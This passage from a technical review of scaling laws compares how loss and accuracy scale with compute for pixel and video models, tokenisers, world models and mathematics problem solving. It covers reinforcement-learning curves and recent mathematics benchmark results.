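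The forecast that pixel-by-pixel modelling will become feasible within five years relies on an estimate that the compute used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, compute grows 1,000- to 3,000-fold in five years, and a 10,000-fold increase takes about six to seven years. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 already used 500 times the projected budget of 10^24 operations. A leading laboratory could therefore pay for a run of that size today, and whether any does depends on what else it could do with the same compute.

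### Cheaper ways to the same accuracy

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that other methods reach comparable accuracy with far less compute. They estimate that one of these, DINO, takes 2.1 × 10^20 operations, nearly 5,000 times fewer than their projected budget. DINO trains a network to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture instead of predicting individual pixels. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, reports 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet after three days of training on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

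The gap has not closed since. *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with DINOv3, a successor to DINO, and reached 83.4% after about 200 passes through ImageNet. Starting with a shallow network and adding layers during training raised this to 83.7% with 14% less compute. The projected line for 64×64 pixels reaches 83.4% at about 7 × 10^23 operations. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a best result of 89.3%, so even a next-pixel model that met the projection would fall short of what image models can do now.

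Yan and colleagues name a second low-compute method, MAE, which hides patches of a picture and trains a network to reconstruct them. They put its compute at 4.6 × 10^20 operations. MAE is a less reliable comparison for linear probes, because Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues got only 60.3% from an MAE network of the same type after 160 passes through ImageNet.

There is still a case for working with single pixels. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, studied image classifiers, which usually divide a picture into a few hundred patches. Accuracy kept improving as the patches shrank to a single pixel each, and a mid-sized classifier that took each picture as 50,176 separate pixels reached 84.6% on ImageNet. Patches therefore lose useful information, but a classifier only takes pixels as input, whereas a next-pixel model must also predict each one.

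An autoregressive model can also predict groups of pixels. *Parallel Rollout Approximation for Pixel-Space Autoregressive Image Generation* (Xu, He and Ke, 2026) divided 256×256 images into 256 patches and trained a 511-million-parameter model to generate them in order. Directly predicting the 768 numbers in a patch led to large errors that accumulated from one patch to the next. The model instead predicts a summary of 16 numbers, which a decoder trained alongside it turns into pixels. Its linear-probe accuracy was 68.8%, nearly the same as iGPT-XL's. By the 6ND rule, training took about 4 × 10^20 operations, or somewhat more because the method passes each image through the network twice. That is around a fiftieth of the compute used for iGPT-XL, on images with 16 times as many pixels. The comparison favors the newer model, which trained only on ImageNet and was given each image's class as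 input, but these advantages are unlikely to explain a fiftyfold difference on their own.

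## Video and the effect of tokenisation

One second of video at 64×64 pixels and 30 frames per second contains about 123,000 pixels. Predicting them one at a time would take a great deal of compute, so autoregressive video models usually predict compressed codes instead. The choice of codes affects the scaling law, which complicates any comparison between video and text.

### The first frame and the later ones

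Henighan and colleagues measured the loss separately for each of the 16 frames in their clips. The first frame has a much higher loss than the rest because the model has no earlier frame to help predict it, as with a still image. Later frames are easier to predict because each one mostly repeats the frame before.

The fitted constants can be used to estimate how much easier later frames are to predict than the first. A clip has 4,096 tokens, and at 0.95 nats per token its estimated entropy is about 3,890 nats. A still image in the same VQ codes has an estimated entropy of 1,047 nats. If the first frame has the same entropy as a still image, the other 15 average about 190 nats each, less than a fifth as much. The estimate is rough because the still images came from a photo collection and the frames from web video.

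For the final frame, the reducible loss followed a power law in both model size and compute. Henighan and colleagues extrapolated that a model would come within a few nats of perfect prediction at around 10^13 parameters and 10^4 petaflop-days of compute, which is about 1/580 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A near-perfect model of 32×32 still images, by contrast, was far from feasible. The video target is much easier because the model has already seen 15 similar frames and the codes leave out fine detail.

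The forecast's two figures, 10^13 parameters and 10^4 petaflop-days, are hard to reconcile. The same paper's formula for the best model size gives about 210 billion parameters for that budget, roughly a fiftieth of 10^13. But a compute-optimal run stops before the model has converged, so it should need more parameters than a fully trained model to reach the same loss. The parameter forecast is probably too high, because the largest models had not finished converging, which makes them look worse than they are and flattens the trend in model size.

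A compute-optimal run at that budget would also process about 690 billion tokens. At the frame rate of the original clips, that is 24,000 hours of video, compared with the 100 hours the team had.

### Does video scale more slowly than text?

Rajasegaran, Radosavovic and colleagues (2025) later assembled far more footage for *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos*, about 100,000 hours, most of it from HowTo100M, a collection of instructional videos. They trained three Transformers, called Toto, with 120 million, 280 million and 1.1 billion parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens of video and still images. A learned encoder turned each 128×128 frame into 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 8,000, and each training sequence held 16 frames.

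The largest Toto model classified 75.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly and recognised 74.4% of the human actions in Kinetics-400, a standard set of short video clips. Both scores rose steadily with model size. DINOv2, a network of about the same size that does not predict tokens, reached 86.4% and 84.4%. On a real robot arm, a controller using the smallest Toto model picked up a cube in 63% of 16 trials, compared with 75% for a controller using an earlier image encoder.

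To study scaling, Rajasegaran and colleagues trained a separate series of six models with a different tokeniser. The loss followed L = 7.32 × C^−0.0378, where C is compute. They compared this with the GPT-3 law, L = 2.57 × C^−0.048. The two formulas use different units of compute, which affects the coefficients but not the exponents. Taken at face value, the exponents mean that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 8.3% for video and 10.5% for text. Halving the loss would take 92 million times the compute for video and 1.9 million times for text. The researchers wrote that the two laws "are not comparable directly", but concluded that autoregressive video models scale more slowly than language models.

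Neither formula has a constant, so, as with the image curves, the fitted exponent depends on how much of the loss is still reducible. The 2020 video curve, which has an exponent of 0.14 and a constant of 0.95 nats per token, shows how large this effect can be. The last column below gives the exponent that a pure power law would have if fitted around each budget.

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Total loss (nats per token) | Reducible share | Apparent exponent |
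|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.54 | 38% | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 1.37 | 31% | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 24% | 0.034 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 19% | 0.027 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 15% | 0.020 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 11% | 0.015 |

At 1 petaflop-day, a true exponent of 0.14 appears to be 0.027. The same curve appears to fall faster than the GPT-3 law for budgets below about 0.003 petaflop-days and more slowly for larger ones. Toto's exponent of 0.0378 lies in the middle of the range of apparent exponents, so it is compatible with a true exponent of 0.14 and with many other values.

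The GPT-3 exponent has the same problem, because text also has some irreducible loss. Comparing the two exponents therefore cannot establish whether models learn video more slowly than text. The Toto fit does support the narrower claim that, with that tokeniser and over that range of compute, the total loss per token fell by about 8% for each tenfold increase in compute.

Rajasegaran and colleagues attributed the slower rate to redundancy between frames and suggested that more compact tokens would help. Their fit does not test this explanation, since all six models used the same tokeniser.

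### World models of a video game

A tokeniser can describe a frame with many simple tokens or with fewer tokens that each carry more information. More tokens mean more computation per frame, but each token is easier to predict. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) examines how this choice affects the best split of compute between model size and data.

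Their data was 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, an online combat game for two teams of four, and included the images and the players' controller inputs. They trained world models, which predict the next image from earlier images and actions, and imitation models, which predict the player's next action. One tokeniser turned each frame into 256 tokens and the other into 540. A simplified imitation model received each frame as a single list of numbers instead of as tokens.

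The table gives the exponent relating the best model size to compute. The first column of results comes from the best models observed at each compute budget, and the second from a formula fitted to all the training curves.

| Model | Exponent from the best models | Exponent from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| World model, 256 tokens per frame | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| World model, 540 tokens per frame | 0.62 | 0.78 |
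| Imitation, 540 tokens per frame | not measurable | 0.32 |
| Imitation, one input per frame | 0.66 | 0.47 |

With 256 tokens per frame, extra compute should go equally to model size and data, as with text. With 540 tokens, more of it should go to model size. Given a thousand times the compute, the best model would be about 30 times larger in the first case and about 72 times larger in the second. Pearce and colleagues contrast this with the 2020 paper, which reported that the best model size grows as compute to the power of about 0.7, whatever the tokeniser.

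However, the two experiments differ in more than the number of tokens. The 256-token models trained on one map of the game, and the 540-token models trained on all seven. The frames were 128×128 pixels for the first and 180×300 for the second, so each token covers more pixels in the 540-token models (100, compared with 64). The exponent for 540 tokens is also not well determined, because the two methods give 0.62 and 0.78.

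A smaller experiment isolates the effect better. Pearce and colleagues encoded each image from recordings of a robot arm with 16, 36, 64, 100 or 256 tokens, keeping the resolution the same, and trained five sizes of world model on each version. The exponent rose with the number of tokens, and three repetitions gave the same trend. However, these models had at most a million parameters, and estimates from such small models have been misleading before. The result also lacks a clear theoretical explanation. The team expected easier tokens to require both a smaller model and less data, but could not say which requirement would shrink more.

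One larger run supports the 256-token fit. It used a model with 894 million parameters and about ten times the compute of the earlier runs. At 1.6 × 10^21 operations, the model's size and amount of training data were close to the predicted best values. This comparison somewhat overstates the agreement, because the team chose the point on the training curve closest to the predicted loss.

The task matters as well as the tokeniser. In the imitation models, only the 16 action tokens count towards the loss, which is 3% of the 556 tokens for each frame and action. At 10^19 operations, the best imitation model has 11 million parameters, a tenth of the size of the best world model that uses the same tokens. The team reproduced the effect with small models of Shakespeare's text. When only the last of 16 characters counted towards the loss, and the model had to predict only which of two arbitrary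 groups that character belonged to, the exponent fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

Giving the imitation model one input per frame raises the exponent from 0.32 to 0.47 when both values come from the fitted formula. The higher value of 0.66 comes from a different method, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.32.

### Counting bytes instead of tokens

Text allows a cleaner test, because every tokeniser starts from the same bytes. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, trained 988 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. They used the Byte Latent Transformer, a network that reads single bytes and groups them into segments. They varied the average segment length from 1 to 12 bytes, which changed the compression without changing the vocabulary or the number of parameters. They also trained 320 models with conventional tokenisers.

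Let T be the average number of bytes per token and B the number of bytes in the training data, so that the number of tokens is B/T. The compute is then about 6NB/T. For the first group of models, the best amount of data and the best model size followed

B ∝ C^0.475 × T^0.479 and N ∝ C^0.525 × T^0.521

Stronger compression reduces the compute needed to process each byte, and under these exponents the compute saved goes almost equally to more data and a larger model. The ratio of bytes to parameters therefore falls by only about 10% as compression increases from 1 to 12 bytes per token. At 10^20 operations, the best ratio for English was about 60 bytes per parameter.

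The best number of tokens per parameter depends heavily on the tokeniser. Sixty bytes per parameter means 60 tokens per parameter when each token is one character, 13 with a common tokeniser that averages 4.57 bytes per token, and 5 at 12 bytes per token. The familiar value of 20 applies only to the usual kind of tokeniser. Even for that kind, Porian and colleagues found a value of 14 to 16 after tuning their training settings, which is closer to 13 than to 20.

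Limisiewicz and colleagues also found that the best ratio of bytes to parameters varies between languages. It was 62 for English and about 96 for both Russian and Hindi, which take at least twice as many bytes as English to express the same content. As a control, the team inserted a meaningless byte between the bytes of English text, doubling its length without adding information. The best ratio would have stayed at 62 if only the number of bytes mattered, and doubled to 124 if only the information mattered. It rose to 91, so neither alone determines the ratio.

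These results partly conflict with those from the game. Pearce and colleagues also tested text, and found a model-size exponent of 0.66 with single characters and 0.44 with GPT-2's tokeniser. In the larger study, compression changed the ratio of tokens to parameters but left the exponent near 0.5. Its formula has only one compute exponent for all compression rates, so a small drift could go undetected, but a difference as large as that between 0.44 and 0.66 should have been visible in the fits. The larger study is the better guide for text. Nobody has run a similar experiment on images or video.

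### How much compression is best?

To compare tokenisers fairly, Limisiewicz and colleagues measured the loss in bits per byte of text. The best compression rate fell slowly as the compute budget grew, from 3.7 bytes per token at 10^20 operations to 3.3 at 2 × 10^21. Moderate departures from the best rate raised the loss only slightly. At the largest budget, tokenisers with 3.71 and 4.57 bytes per token gave losses of 0.847 and 0.848 bits per byte. Predicting single characters gave 0.903, which the common tokeniser matched with about a sixth of the compute.

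With images, as with text, more compute favours less compression. *When Worse is Better* compared tokenisers by how closely the generated images resembled real ones, because loss per token rises with codebook size. A codebook of about 1,000 entries gave better images than one of 131,000 when compute was scarce, and worse ones when it was plentiful. Models with about 110 million parameters used compute more efficiently with fewer tokens per image, while those with 340 or 550 million could benefit from longer sequences.

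A tokeniser can also make tokens easier to predict without reducing their number. The same study trained its tokeniser together with a small network that predicted each token from the earlier ones, which made the tokens more predictable. They reproduced the original pictures slightly less well, but the generator needed 1.5 to 2.5 times less compute for the same quality. A scaling curve fitted to such a generator therefore depends on the tokeniser as much as on the pictures.

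### What one token covers

Some video researchers use the ratio of training tokens to parameters from work on text, although their tokens are very different. *VideoFlexTok* (2026) introduces a tokeniser that orders the tokens for each moment of a video from coarse to fine, so that a model can generate only the first few and a decoder can fill in the detail. The tokeniser needs 672 tokens for a ten-second video, compared with 5,376 for a standard grid. To study scaling, the team trained text-to-video models with 400 million to 5.2 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio they took from work on text. They did not measure the best ratio for video.

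Among the studies of images and video discussed so far, the amount of picture behind each token varies more than ten-thousandfold:

| Models | Input | Tokens | Pixels per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 image models | one 32×32 image | 3,072 | 0.33 |
| Next-pixel models of 2025 | one 32×32 image | 1,024 | 1 |
| 2020 video models | one 64×64 frame | 256 | 16 |
| Toto | one 128×128 frame | 256 | 64 |
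| Game world models, larger tokeniser | one 180×300 frame | 540 | 100 |
| Coarse-to-fine video tokens | 81 frames of 256×256 | 672 | 7,900 |

Token counts can be misleading when comparing models, as the first two rows show. At around 1 petaflop-day, the 2020 fits for 32×32 images imply about 330 tokens per parameter, while Yan and colleagues found a best ratio of more than 400. The later models train on almost four times as many images per parameter, even though the token ratios are similar, because their tokens are whole pixels rather than single colour values. In bytes of uncompressed picture, the ratios are about 330 and 1,200 per parameter, compared with 60 for English text. The losses are also hard to compare, because one is averaged over colour values and the other over pixels.

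A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is probably far too low for video tokens from a fixed grid. The game world models did best with about 140 to 330 tokens per parameter, calculated from their sizes and compute budgets, and the 2020 video fit gives about 160 at 1 petaflop-day. A coarse-to-fine token carries much more information, so its best ratio could be lower, but nobody has published a measurement.

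The assumption of 20 tokens per parameter matters for the main efficiency result in *VideoFlexTok*, that a model with 1.1 billion parameters generated videos about as well as one with 5.2 billion that used a standard grid. If that ratio is much too little data for grid tokens, the larger model was at a disadvantage. The ratio also means that, at the token counts for ten-second videos, a model with compact tokens would see eight times as many videos as a grid model of the same size.

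### Larger models of driving and robots

Companies use these curves to plan expensive video models. In *GAIA-1*, Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023) trained an autoregressive world model on 4,700 hours of driving in London, with 576 tokens per frame. They predicted its final loss by fitting a power law plus a constant to smaller runs. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to diffusion models of driving video to plan a run with 9 billion parameters.

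*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger scaling study of world models for robots, and its models predict numerical features of images instead of discrete tokens. A fixed network turns each camera image into a grid of these features. Transformers then predict the features of the next frame from earlier frames and the robot's actions, and feed their predictions back in to predict later frames. The models have 22 million to 8 billion parameters and trained on 15,000 hours of video, with up to 9.5 × 10^22 operations (1,100 petaflop-days). The loss is the average absolute difference between predicted and actual features over nine steps.

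The team fitted several curves to the models with up to 2 billion parameters and used them to predict the loss of those with 4 and 8 billion. The best was

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the constant, and A, α and γ are fitted. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss follows a parabola instead of a straight line. The table compares this curve with the 2020 formula and with a broken power law with one break. The two test sets are DROID, recorded on a real robot arm, and RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen.

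| Curve | Constant, DROID | Constant, RoboCasa | Prediction error, DROID | Prediction error, RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law plus constant | 0.182 | 0.075 | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Parabola plus constant | 0.218 | 0.171 | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Broken power law | about 0.2 | about 0.17 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |

The 2020 formula predicted the larger models with two to three times the error of the best curve. The comparison somewhat favours the best curve, however, because the team chose it by its error on these same models.

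The curves differ much more in their predictions for further scaling. At 10^22 operations, the first two both give a loss of about 0.234 on DROID. More compute could still remove 22% of that loss according to the power law, but only 7% according to the parabola. Zholus and colleagues prefer the parabola and conclude that their models are close to saturation with their current data and training method.

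The constant is not an estimate of entropy. The models make a single prediction instead of assigning probabilities, so when several futures are possible, even a very large model will miss most of them. The constant also depends on the training method. It fell on both test sets when the team had the models look ten steps ahead instead of two in the final phase of training and added higher-resolution images.

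## Mathematical problem solving

A school mathematics exercise has one right answer, which a model has to find by carrying out a procedure. Henighan and colleagues included such exercises in their 2020 experiments to see whether scaling laws also hold for data with no real randomness. The exercises had a difficulty setting, so the team could also measure how well models did on problems harder than any in their training data.

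### Generated exercises

The exercises came from a program that Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) presented in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*. It covers algebra, arithmetic, calculus, probability and several other topics, mostly at the level taught in school up to age 16. One problem gives the equations −42r + 27c = −1167 and 130r + 4c = 372 and asks for r, which is 4. Another defines three functions and asks for g(h(f(x))). For most types of question, the program picks the answer first and works backwards, because problems built at random tend to be trivial or impossibly hard.

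The 2020 models processed the problems as plain characters and had to give the answer immediately after the question, with no room to write intermediate steps. In the first example, the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the character "4" right after the question.

The difficulty setting, s, measures how varied the questions are. At setting s, the program ensures that no question has a probability above 10^−s, usually by drawing numbers from larger ranges as s increases. Each type of question therefore has roughly a thousand versions at setting 3 and ten billion at setting 10. Henighan and colleagues trained their models on an even mix of settings 3 to 10. The standard test of familiar problems uses setting 8. The standard test of harder problems uses setting 12, and some of its questions combine more operations. The team also generated their own test sets at every setting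 from 1 to 19.

### Equal training loss, equal results

At each test difficulty, the loss fell with model size as a power law plus a constant, and both the exponent and the constant varied with difficulty. Larger models did better on problems beyond difficulty setting 10, which were absent from the training data. This may be because a large model learns a more general method than a small one. If so, it should do better on hard problems even when both models do equally well on the training problems.

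Henighan and colleagues checked this by comparing models of different sizes at the same training loss, which a large model reaches in fewer steps than a small one. The models had nearly the same loss and accuracy as each other at every difficulty plotted. Larger models therefore did better on harder problems almost entirely because their training loss was lower. The team had found the same pattern when they tested their image models on a second collection of photographs, and Kaplan and colleagues had found it for text.

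Forecasters can use small models to find the curve that links training loss to performance on hard problems, then apply it to large models. Henighan and colleagues expected some loss to remain on problems above difficulty setting 10 even if the training loss fell to zero, so a model could master the exercises it trained on and still make mistakes on harder ones.

### Memorised problems and confident mistakes

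A model can also reach a low training loss by memorising the easy problems, which recur often. Training for the minimum of 250,000 steps covers about 131 billion characters. Questions in the released data have at most 160 characters and answers at most 30, so this is at least 690 million problems, or about 86 million at each difficulty setting. With a hundred types of question, each problem at setting 3 would appear about 860 times, while only about one in 10,000 of those at setting 10 would appear at all.

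This repetition may be why the training loss fitted a power law poorly. The loss also rose more sharply with difficulty from setting 10 onwards, which Henighan and colleagues took as a sign of some overfitting. The test at setting 8 may include problems from the training data, but the harder test cannot.

The team left two types of problem out of the main trends. Both ask for the probability of drawing certain letters from a collection without replacement, with more draws than in training. On these problems, the larger models that had a higher loss also had a higher accuracy. This can happen because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% on each of ten problems, but always gives some wrong answer 40%. If it chooses the most probable answer, it gets none right, and its loss is 1.20 nats per problem. A larger model that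 gives the right answer 99% on five problems and 0.1% on the other five gets half of them right, but its loss is 3.46 nats per problem.

The smooth trend on harder problems also depends on averaging across question types. For individual types, the loss followed an approximate power law in model size for most types in the familiar test, but for only two in the harder one.

A small experiment with the GPT-3 models shows that behaviour can change in stages as models grow, while the loss on the right answer falls smoothly. When asked for 6 times 4, the smallest models assigned more probability to small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger models assigned more to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest assigned high probability to 24.

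### Predicting one loss from another

Later research on language models turned the finding about equal training loss into an equation. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six collections of text and code. They then tested the models on data from other sources and found that

L₁ ≈ K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

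L₀ is the model's loss on the kind of data it was trained on, and L₁ is its loss on the other data. E₀ is the irreducible loss for the training data, and E₁ is the loss a perfect model of the training data would have on the other data. K and κ are fitted constants. Model size does not appear in the equation, so two models with the same L₀ should have the same L₁.

If κ is above 1, improvements in L₀ bring smaller and smaller improvements in L₁, as happened when models trained on text with little or no code were tested on code. For question-answering tasks, κ was often below 1, so the benefit grew as L₀ fell. E₁ could be well above the loss a model would reach by training directly on the other data. Similarly, some loss would remain on the harder exercises even after perfect training.

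Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted similar curves between models trained on different collections. These curves predicted the losses of six models with 3.3 billion parameters, each trained with 20 times the largest compute budget used for fitting. The equation linking these models also implies that the best model size for a given compute budget is the same for every collection. This was roughly true of the six collections, but they cautioned that it might fail elsewhere. Limisiewicz and colleagues later found that the best ratio of bytes to parameters differs between English and Russian, which suggests that the implication does not always hold.

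In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied what determines the curve by comparing groups of saved models, more than 6,000 in all, that differed in one respect, such as training data, tokeniser or architecture. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokeniser or architecture usually made little difference, even between Transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect.

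This supports the 2020 result but narrows it, because equal training loss leads to equal performance on other data only if the models learned from the same data. A larger model trained on the same exercises should stay on the same curve, while one also trained on textbooks could follow a different curve.

Both studies measured the loss on the right answer rather than the share of questions answered correctly, and the two don't always improve together. One Mamba model never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, yet its loss on the right answers followed the fitted curve. The tests were also mostly short questions about science, common sense and general knowledge, so they provide little evidence about problems that need many steps.

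### How models learn mathematics now

The mathematics models of 2020 learned only from exercises. Current models first learn to predict very large amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. Developers also let the model do more computation per answer, by writing out long reasoning or making several attempts.

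*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes how quickly the compute used for reinforcement learning has grown. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics processor) to train R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, which was 3.75% of the compute used to train the underlying model on text. OpenAI increased the amount more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. In most of the paper's own experiments, the model could write up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning before its solution.

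Training loss on exercises does not reflect the effects of these methods, so researchers have begun to fit curves to the share of problems a model solves.

### Laws for the share of problems solved

A common measure is pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a pass-at-1 of 5% and a pass-at-100 of 99.4%. If a model makes n attempts and s are correct, the usual estimate is

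pass-at-k = 1 − (n−s choose k) / (n choose k)

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) fitted three laws to this measure. They used saved versions of the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and trained on up to 300 billion tokens of text. They tested the models on 128 primary-school word problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH.

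| Input to the law | Formula for −ln(pass-at-k) |
|---|---|
| Training compute C | E + C₀/C^α |
| Parameters N and training tokens D | E + N₀/N^β + D₀/D^γ |
| Probability G that the model gives to the reference solutions | E + K·(−ln G)^κ |

All the constants depend on k, the number of attempts. On GSM8K, the compute exponent α rises from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000, while the constant E falls from about 2 to zero. On MATH with 10,000 attempts, α is 0.58 and E is 0.45.

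To test the laws, Schaeffer and colleagues predicted the performance of the Pythia model trained with the most compute, 2.16 × 10^22 operations (250 petaflop-days), from models trained with less. With compute as the input and up to 100 attempts, the prediction became reliable once the fit included models with at least a hundredth of the target's compute. The error was then about 10% of −ln(pass-at-k), so for a true pass rate of 10% the prediction could range from 8% to 13%. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models with at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute. Using parameters and tokens as separate inputs fit the existing models more closely but hardly improved the predictions.

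The law based on reference solutions looks the most promising for long-range forecasts. On GSM8K, its constants barely changed even when the fit used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. However, its predictions were no more accurate overall, and on MATH its exponent was stable over only about a hundredfold range of compute. Like the loss-to-loss curves, the law converts one measure of a model into another, so a forecaster would also have to predict G for a model that does not exist yet.

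The fitted constants suggest that these laws should not be extrapolated much further. For a single attempt on GSM8K, the compute law has a constant of 2, which would cap the pass rate at e^−2, or 14%, regardless of compute. The law with parameters and tokens has a constant of 3.87, which would cap it at 2%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the two constants are equal if developers always split compute optimally between parameters and tokens. The Pythia models did not follow the optimal split, which may explain part of the difference. Models that now solve research-level problems have clearly passed both limits, but they used different data and training methods and were not just larger versions of Pythia.

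### Curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems. They measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems that they kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. The score followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

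R is the score after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the rise is. If B is 2, which is close to the value for the paper's best method, a ninefold increase in compute takes the model from 10% to 90% of the gain.

Late in training, when C is much larger than C_mid, this curve is nearly the same as the 2020 formula. The gap between the score and the ceiling shrinks approximately as (C_mid/C)^B, so the share of wrong answers follows a power law plus a constant. The sigmoid differs mainly at the start, when progress is slow.

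In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The measured scores stayed close to the prediction, which is good evidence that a stable training method gives predictable results over a doubling of compute.

The ceiling depends as much on the method as on the mathematics. Doing the calculations in the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs of the same method differed by only about two percentage points. Allowing longer reasoning slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model exceeded the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute that the smaller model used.

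Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared model sizes more systematically, using the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a power law without a constant to the share of wrong answers, L:

ln L = −k(N) · ln C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

The exponent k rises with model size N but approaches a limit, K_max. Fits to models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted the exponent of the 72-billion-parameter model well. The gains from size were already shrinking in this size range, and for small compute budgets the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one. Repeating the same problems up to 25 times did no clear harm when the total number of training examples stayed the same, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting.

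This formula has no ceiling below 100%, while the best method of Khatri and colleagues levels off at about 61% on their problems. Each formula fits its own data, but a good fit is weak evidence of where the ceiling is, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the curves were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted its average score better.

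Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between performance on the training problems and performance elsewhere, so unlike in the 2020 experiments, the first is not enough to predict the second. Tan and colleagues found steady gains on other easy and hard mathematics tests but only marginal gains in programming and science, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' scores on many tests outside mathematics moved in opposite directions.

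Even on a single test, whether a model improves can depend on the number of attempts it gets. Cheng and colleagues often found that reinforcement learning raised pass-at-1 but lowered pass-at-1,024, especially in mathematics. The model became more likely to use a method that usually works and less likely to use the rarer methods that solve the remaining problems. Across 240 questions on various subjects, the average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one planning task, however, pass-at-1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass-at-1,024 from 34% to 51%. A pass-at-k law fitted before reinforcement learning may therefore not hold afterwards, particularly for large k.

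### From exercises to open problems

Tier 4 is the research-level section of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, henry (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and solved the last problem that every earlier AI system had failed to solve.

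AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had left open. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model had helped solve long-standing open problems by the time of its release. Benchmarks now use open problems too. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

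AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in some other fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index. It scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### What the 2020 curve could have told a forecaster

The 2020 curve was most useful as qualitative evidence that transformers got better at exact procedures along the same kind of curve as at predicting photographs, and that the improvement extended to problems harder than those in training. This was a reason to doubt that mathematics was out of reach for models that predict the next token.

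The curve would have been far too pessimistic as a numerical forecast. For problems a little harder than those in training, the compute fit is L = 0.14 + (1.4 × 10^−5 / C)^0.17. At 5.8 million petaflop-days, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, this gives a loss of 0.15 nats per character. The model would then typically give the correct ten-character answer a probability of about 22%. Unlimited compute would raise this to only 25%, because nearly all of the remaining loss is the fitted constant, which Henighan and colleagues distrusted.

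The forecast fails because developers later changed the conditions it assumes. It assumes that a model learns only from generated exercises, by predicting the given answers, and that it answers without writing out intermediate steps. The loss-to-loss studies suggest that new training data alone would be enough to move a model onto a different curve. The 2020 experiments did not measure the effect of reinforcement learning or of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

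The slow, steady fall of a loss curve also would not have suggested a rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, but a sigmoid can produce such a rise without any break in the trend. If the score starts at zero, the ceiling is 100% and B is 2, the rise takes only a 28-fold increase in compute. This calculation is only an illustration, because the actual gain came from several generations of models and methods, not from one training run. A sigmoid would also have been hard to use to predict the rise. In July 2025, a score of 5% was compatible with a ceiling of either 10% or 100%, and Khatri and colleagues leave the earliest part of training out of their fits because including it makes the estimates unstable.

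## Does lower loss bring better performance on visual tasks?

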